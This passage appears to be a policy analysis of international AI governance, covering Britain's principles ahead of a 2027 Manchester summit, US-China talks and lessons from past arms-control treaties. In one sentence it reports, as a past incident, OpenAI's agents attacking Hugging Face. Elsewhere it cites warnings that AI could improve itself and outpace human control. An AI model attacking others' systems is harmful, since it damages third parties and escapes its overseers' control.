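The British plan is also short of detail and time. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said that the four principles needed a lot of work, and a Labour MP told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted. British officials planned to raise the principles privately in Miami, where they expected no separate session on AI. The leaders' representatives (sherpas) would begin detailed talks in 2027. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026), and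 Burnham told MPs that the summit would be too late to agree safeguards.

Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact fails, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law. Passing a national law first would be more useful, because other governments could copy it and the compact could build on it.

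### Both at once

Parallel tracks let each group start with what it can deliver. The United States and China could work on crisis messages and military AI, which outsiders cannot control, while other states agreed on product tests, incident reports and training for inspectors. The Norwegian-Finnish call and the UN's panel and dialogue already cover part of the second track.

Negotiations on computer security show that parallel negotiating tracks can converge. A UN expert group produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015, then deadlocked. In 2018 the General Assembly created two bodies, one sponsored by Russia and open to every member, the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same norms in 2021, though the norms are still voluntary, and a single permanent body has since replaced the open one. The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* concludes from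 this history that adversaries can agree on norms only when both take part, and that this kind of process is too slow for AI.

Separate negotiations can also block each other. In 2008 more than 100 countries agreed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China stayed out and discussed milder limits under the same Geneva convention that now deals with autonomous weapons. In November 2011 supporters of the ban rejected those limits because they feared a weaker treaty would make the weapons look acceptable, so the countries with the largest stocks are bound by neither the ban nor the limits. Supporters of a strict AI accord could face the same choice if Washington and Beijing agreed on a weaker one. The two powers could also cite their bilateral talks as a reason to stay out of wider ones.

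### Where the analysts disagree

An Indian defence and technology adviser argues in the Indian Express that no AI regime can succeed without China, because it is the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability and developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on its openly available models. Without China, the adviser says, a regime would become a Western club and invite a rival Chinese one. The adviser still wants middle powers to begin now, on a structure "both giants can later join".

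The British journalist Andrew Marr doubts that Britain can do much. He argues in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause* that if politicians ordered American laboratories to stop, the technology would leap ahead in China, so any control needs both countries. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), sees a real chance for Britain to gain influence if it built many more data centres and developed models that anyone can download. The same article quotes the Guardian's Robert Booth comparing Britain's hoped-for role to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. But Macmillan had the advantage of governing a nuclear power, and Britain negotiated the 1963 test ban in Moscow as one of its founders.

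The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that agreements made before powerful AI arrives are nearly impossible. He says the United States needs little from other countries on AI, and that a Chinese-led effort without strong American support would probably fail. He also argues that middle powers care less and know less than the governments they want to constrain, and that Washington might see their proposals as a way to catch up. He expects short, narrow deals after crises, and wants experts to prepare modular texts that leaders could adopt at a late-night summit.

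Leicht wrote before the United States and China agreed on their channel, and his claim about middle powers' expertise has not held up well. The American government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At least one middle power therefore has considerable expertise. His point about bargaining power is stronger, as the American victory over the minimum tax showed.

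Much of this disagreement depends on how much time is left. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Although "highly uncertain", it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, told Politico that full technical standards would take years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest models at the time of the Manchester summit will have used nearly five times as much as those at the time of the Miami summit.

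A short timetable most weakens the case for talks that need everyone's agreement. Negotiators wrote the 2017 nuclear ban in months because they wanted the same thing, and the 1963 treaty in days once its founders had dropped the part they could not settle. With more time, the slower British approach would make more sense, because governments could correct a weak first text.

Analysts also differ over whether agreeing on a treaty text early makes a great power more determined to stay out. The nuclear ban is weak evidence that it does, because the nuclear powers had boycotted the talks before there was a text to reject. The American letter of 2020 is better evidence, since it shows a holdout starting to work against a treaty because others were joining. By contrast, the approaching start date of the chemical weapons ban helped persuade the United States to join. The chemical industry could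 accept that treaty, whereas the nuclear ban would have required the United States to give up its arsenal.

This suggests that the founders of an AI accord should begin with duties that the leading companies have already accepted. Six American companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord, so a rule on independent checks would require less of them than a cap on training. The first sherpa meetings could show whether the early text is helping, which would be the case if American officials proposed changes to the British standards, or provoking opposition, if they pressed other governments to drop the standards.

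Leicht's expectation that agreements will follow crises has some support. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, Washington proposed the incident channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Burnham's warning came days after a cyberattack on Britain's pensions ministry. Prepared texts may be enough if governments can recover from the first great AI disaster. Otherwise, only rules already in force would help, and they would have to cover the United States and China.

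States outside the two great powers therefore have little reason to delay tests and incident reports that protect their own people. They can also finish drafting limits that fail if one leading developer stays out, but should not expect them to work until Washington and Beijing accept them. Trump will be president until January 2029, and Marr thinks the Democrats would be more interested in such an agreement. A draft from 2027 would be ready for a new president to sign, but the models it was written to cover would be more than a year old.
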